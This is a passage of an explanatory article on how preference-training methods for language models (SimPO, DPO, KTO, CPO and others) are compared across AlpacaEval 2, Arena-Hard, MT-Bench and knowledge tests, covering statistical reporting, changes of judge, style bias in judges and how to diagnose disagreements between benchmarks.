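Choosing settings on separate prompts and running the final test once keeps selection from inflating the score. Qu and colleagues used part of Anthropic's dialogue data to narrow down the settings for their method before the main AlpacaEval 2 evaluation, then ran the same checkpoints on MT-Bench without further tuning. Because the dialogue data only narrowed the settings to a range, this limited selection on AlpacaEval 2 but did not rule it out.

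Comparing many methods creates a similar problem. Nine methods form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. A paper should name its main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold.

### The minimum a paper should report

Many papers give an error bar without explaining what it measures. The author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state which source of variation it covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. For a comparison of preference methods, a paper should include at least:

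- The number of items, the number of answers per item, and the score with its standard error.
- The difference between the main methods, with a paired 95% interval. For the similar models in the example above, this would be "+3.0 points, 95% interval +1.2 to +4.9, 1,319 problems, one answer each".
- The result for every item, so that readers can make other paired comparisons.
- The number of training seeds and the score for each one. Three per method is a reasonable minimum. If there was only one, the claim should be about those checkpoints and not about the methods.
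- The number of settings tried for each method and the data used to choose among them.
- The judge version, decoding settings, evaluation software and hardware.

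## Where the benchmarks disagree and why

Some conflicts between benchmarks are too large to be noise. An SFT model that came last on Arena-Hard in 2024 came first when another team tested the same checkpoint in 2026 with a different judge.

### SimPO's results on three chat suites

Meng and colleagues trained four starting models with nine methods and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench. SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all four, 3.6 to 4.8 points ahead of the next method, and the highest raw win rate. It also led on Arena-Hard, except with Mistral 7B Instruct, where CPO had the top score:

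| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Answer length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,676 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 2,193 | 21.0 | 6.6 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 24.5 | 1,784 | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 1,808 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| RRHF | 25.3 | 24.8 | 1,927 | 18.1 | 6.5 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 23.6 | 1,901 | 17.9 | 6.4 |
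| ORPO | 24.5 | 24.9 | 2,022 | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1 | 24.6 | 2,088 | 18.9 | 6.5 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 28.8 | 3,245 | 22.6 | 6.3 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 20.3 | 2,024 | 16.2 | 6.4 |

MT-Bench scores differ so little between methods that chance could explain the gaps, and the winner depends on the judge. SimPO was first or tied for first on all four starting models when GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, but first on none when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 scored the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct slightly below the original model, 8.0 against 8.1, although SimPO had raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%.

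CPO ranks first on Arena-Hard but eighth of the nine methods on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Its answers are about 50% longer than SimPO's on both suites. Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers because it has no length penalty.

The raw AlpacaEval 2 scores can be used to check this, since they have no length correction either. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

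| Correlation with Arena-Hard over nine methods | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | −0.14 | 0.78 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The raw and length-controlled scores come from the same answers and verdicts, so the length correction alone accounts for the difference between the two rows. The correction matters much more for Mistral than for Llama. The longest Mistral answers are 82% longer than the shortest, compared with 20% for Llama.

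Length correction doesn't fully explain CPO's result. Even on the raw AlpacaEval 2 score, SimPO leads CPO by 6.0 points, while on Arena-Hard it trails by 1.6. The Arena-Hard gap is about one standard error, so the two methods are roughly level there. Arena-Hard's more technical prompts and older baseline could also contribute to the difference between the benchmarks, as could decoding, since Meng and colleagues used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard but a temperature of 0.5 for AlpacaEval 2. Their results can't separate these causes.

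Longer answers do not always score higher on Arena-Hard. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO on Mistral 7B Base, the model's Arena-Hard answers became 22% longer and its score fell from 16.6% to 9.4%. The model had started to write long, repetitive text.

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, and AlpacaEval 2 both showed that SimPO training improved Gemma 2 9B, but AlpacaEval 2 rated the result much more highly. In September 2024, the trained model ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, up from 36th before training, and was the best model there with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 put it well above GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

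### The SFT model that went from last to first

Arena-Hard v0.1 depends on a particular version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-1106-preview, as its judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and for gpt-4-0314, which wrote the baseline answers, and recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. A post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, confirms that the judge is no longer available. Losing the baseline model does less harm because researchers can reuse its existing answers, whereas the judge has to read every new answer.

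Qu and colleagues therefore tested the Llama 3 8B Base checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. They ran both the v0.1 prompts and the hard prompts from v2.0:

| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 (%) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (%) | v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
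| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |

The table leaves out CPO and SLiC-HF because the SimPO paper gives two different original scores for each. For CPO, the main table has 5.8% and the appendix has 11.6%.

Kendall's correlation between the first two columns is 0.05, so the old ranking barely predicts the new one. Excluding the SFT model raises the correlation to 0.47. Among the preference-trained models in the table, SimPO still ranks first, but the order of DPO, R-DPO and IPO is reversed, as is the order of KTO and ORPO.

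The two GPT-4.1 columns correlate far more strongly, at 0.86, even though they use different prompts and baselines. This makes chance an unlikely explanation. The cause is probably something the two new runs share, perhaps the judge or the way Qu and colleagues generated the answers. They did not isolate the cause, but their chat template, token limit or other generation settings may have differed from those used in 2024.

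When the judge changed, the SFT model gained 23 points, while the six preference-trained models in the table each moved by less than five. CPO also gained at least 10.8 points, reaching 22.4%, which put it ahead of SimPO. A judge that was stricter or more lenient across the board wouldn't explain this pattern, because it would have moved all the scores in the same direction. A preference for short answers could explain the SFT model's gain, since it wrote the shortest ones in the 2024 run, but CPO wrote the longest, and KTO, which wrote the shortest of the six, came last. GPT-4.1 may penalize something that most of these methods teach, or the SFT and CPO answers may have come from different settings.

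Qu and colleagues responded by leaving Arena-Hard out of their main comparison and relying on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. That doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the retired GPT-4 Turbo model was also the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2, and they don't say which judge they used for that benchmark. Their SFT model scored 6.8% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 6.2% in the SimPO paper, so at least this score shows no sign of a similar jump.

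Researchers who use a new judge have to re-score every baseline instead of copying old numbers into the same table. OpenAI announced the old judge's shutdown six months ahead, which was enough time to score the same saved answers with both it and its replacement. An open-weight judge reduces the risk of losing access, because anyone who keeps a copy can run it years later.

### Judged scores against known answers

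A model can also do well with judges and badly on questions that have known answers. For example, the three methods that did best on chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct also lost the most on GSM8K. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) looked for this conflict on a larger scale by comparing the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Arena-Hard uses a model judge and Chatbot Arena uses human votes, while HELM and LiveBench consist mostly of questions with known answers.

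| Correlation (Pearson) | HELM | LiveBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |
| LiveBench | 0.94 | – | – |

The two preference benchmarks agree with each other, and so do the two with known answers, but agreement across the groups is weaker. These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only eight models. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Human votes also correlate only moderately with HELM, so part of the gap comes from differences between human preferences and knowledge tests rather than between the model judge and people.

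Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions to find out what influenced the judge's overall verdict. The new instructions had the judge first give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The researchers averaged the results over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the tested models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

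These correlations don't prove that style decides the verdict. A better model tends to do better on several criteria, and a judge that favors an answer overall may score it higher on all of them. In 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, the verdicts on correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. "Style" also had a broad meaning in the judge's instructions, which favored varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and penalized needless lists and stock introductions.

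A second experiment tests cause and effect more directly. The researchers took the answers of their top-scoring model, a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO, changed them in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to the answers | Loss of score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Text made as short as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96 |

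The losses are relative to the original score. A model with a win rate of 40% would fall to about 35% if every answer contained a factual error, but to less than 2% if the answers had a sarcastic tone.

This is the paper's most striking result, but the edits it compares differ in size. In one example, the model wrote a long plan for a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDF files. The "wrong" version changes one line to tell the user to leave the data in inconsistent formats, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line. The shortened answers may also have lost useful content, because the editing prompt included an instruction to remove helpful tips and code comments. A fairer test would make the central claim of each answer wrong, or add only one sarcastic sentence.

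The rewritten instructions also handicapped the judge by forbidding it to provide its own answers. Arena-Hard normally has the judge solve the problem first, which made GPT-4 accept far fewer wrong mathematics answers in the test by Zheng and colleagues. Norman and colleagues found that judges differ greatly on items with objectively correct answers. The 13% penalty therefore applies to GPT-4o-mini under these instructions, and a stronger judge might penalise errors much more.

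### SOS-Bench and the methods it ranks differently

Feuer and colleagues propose SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) as a complement to judged tests. It combines existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into 152,380 items, each with a known answer.

They used it to test five preference methods applied to an UltraChat SFT model:

| Method | Arena-Hard (%) | Instruction following (%) | World knowledge (%) |
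|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 38.6 | 21.3 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 39.4 | 21.4 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 39.6 | 21.7 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 42.9 | 23.6 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 42.4 | 22.1 |

The Arena-Hard ranking is nearly the reverse of the other two, with a Kendall correlation of −0.8 in each case. The margins of error for instruction following are about 3.5 points, so that ranking could be due to chance. For world knowledge they are about half a point, so ORPO's lead over the other four is probably real.

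DPO lowered world knowledge scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points on each of three SFT models while raising their Arena-Hard scores by 5 to 23 points. Safety improved by 5.0 points on one of the three models and by less than a point on the others. The Arena-Hard results alone would suggest a much bigger improvement than the other tests showed.

One reply is that preference and correctness are different goals. Developers use preference training to make answers clearer, more complete and better suited to the request. It isn't meant to teach new facts, so a weak correlation between judged win rates and knowledge test scores isn't a failure. A judged win rate is the right measure of which answers people would rather receive.

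That reply is sound, but it doesn't justify using a win rate to show that a method makes models more truthful, safer or better at reasoning. Feuer and colleagues criticize such claims, which they found in the abstracts of papers that relied mainly on judged tests. Their own measures have a similar weakness. They count a model as more honest if it scores higher on world knowledge, yet a model that admits what it doesn't know can be more honest than a more knowledgeable one that bluffs.

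### PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on five axes

Another approach keeps the judge but has it assess one quality at a time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the 2023 model LLaMA-7B with four methods on a mixture of instruction and safety data. Llama 3.1 70B then compared each answer with a reference answer on factuality, conciseness, safety and proactivity. A proactive answer refuses a harmful request and offers a safe alternative or explains the risks. They also measured diversity, without a judge, by comparing 16 answers to the same prompt.

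The table shows results at a temperature of 0.1 on prompts from outside the training datasets. The first three columns give the share of answers at least as good as the reference, with proactivity adjusted for how often the model correctly refused.

| Method | Factuality (%) | Conciseness (%) | Proactivity (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.0 | 53.4 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
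| PPO | 58.9 or 65.7 | 58.4 or 17.1 | 42.8 | 18.0 |
| DPO | 63.4 | 31.7 | 55.8 | 12.6 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 37.8 | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| ORPO | 64.2 | 53.0 | 22.0 | 39.0 |

DPO's long answers help explain both its high proactivity and its low conciseness. A judge that gives one overall verdict has to balance proactivity against conciseness, so two judges that weight them differently could rank DPO and ORPO differently without either being wrong. Overall diversity scores differed little between methods.

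PPO has two values in two columns because the paper's tables conflict. Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO best balances conciseness and proactivity. That follows if 58.4% of its answers were concise enough, but if only 17.1% were, PPO would be the least concise method. They also discuss an earlier PPO model that wrote long answers, and its results may have ended up in one of the tables.

The safety result depends on the starting model. With LLaMA-7B at a temperature of 1.0, DPO answered 11.0% of the harmful requests in this test and KTO answered 28.6%. With Qwen2, DPO answered more than KTO, 42.4% compared with 16.9%. The researchers tuned few settings besides PPO's KL penalty, so better settings might also change the ranking.

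The judge was much more reliable on some axes than on others. It matched human labels 98.4% of the time on whether an answer to a harmful request was unsafe, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. Those labels had only two options, so 63.2% may be little better than chance. The human check used answers from four other models, including the judge itself, rather than from the LLaMA-7B models in the comparison.

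### How to diagnose a disagreement

1. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the two methods on each test. If either gap could be zero, the tests may not disagree at all. Most conflicts that involve MT-Bench end here.
2. Check whether both tests scored the same answers. If a new judge changed the order, give it the answers from the old run. For the Llama 3 Base models, an SFT model that still came first would implicate GPT-4.1, and one that fell back to last would implicate the way the new answers were generated.
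3. Read about 20 answers from the model whose rank changed most. Look for empty or cut-off answers and stray template markers. In Feuer and colleagues' tests, switching the chat template lowered one Mistral model's average on LiveBench from 14.1% to 3.8%, while changes to temperature and search settings moved a Llama model by about three points.
4. Compare the scores with and without corrections for length and formatting, using the same verdicts. If the order changes, report both scores and the average lengths.
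5. Change the baseline, the judge's instructions, the judge and the prompts one at a time. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Feuer and colleagues found that the baseline and the instructions affected Arena-Hard rankings most. Replacing the questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums had little effect.
6. Take a sample of prompts on which two judges chose different winners, and have people label them without seeing either verdict. Ask separately which answer they prefer and which is correct, because one judge may be right about the first question and the other about the second.
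7. If the conflict remains, treat the tests as measures of different qualities and don't average them. A method that wins on Arena-Hard and loses on world knowledge has support for a claim about preference, but not for one about accuracy.
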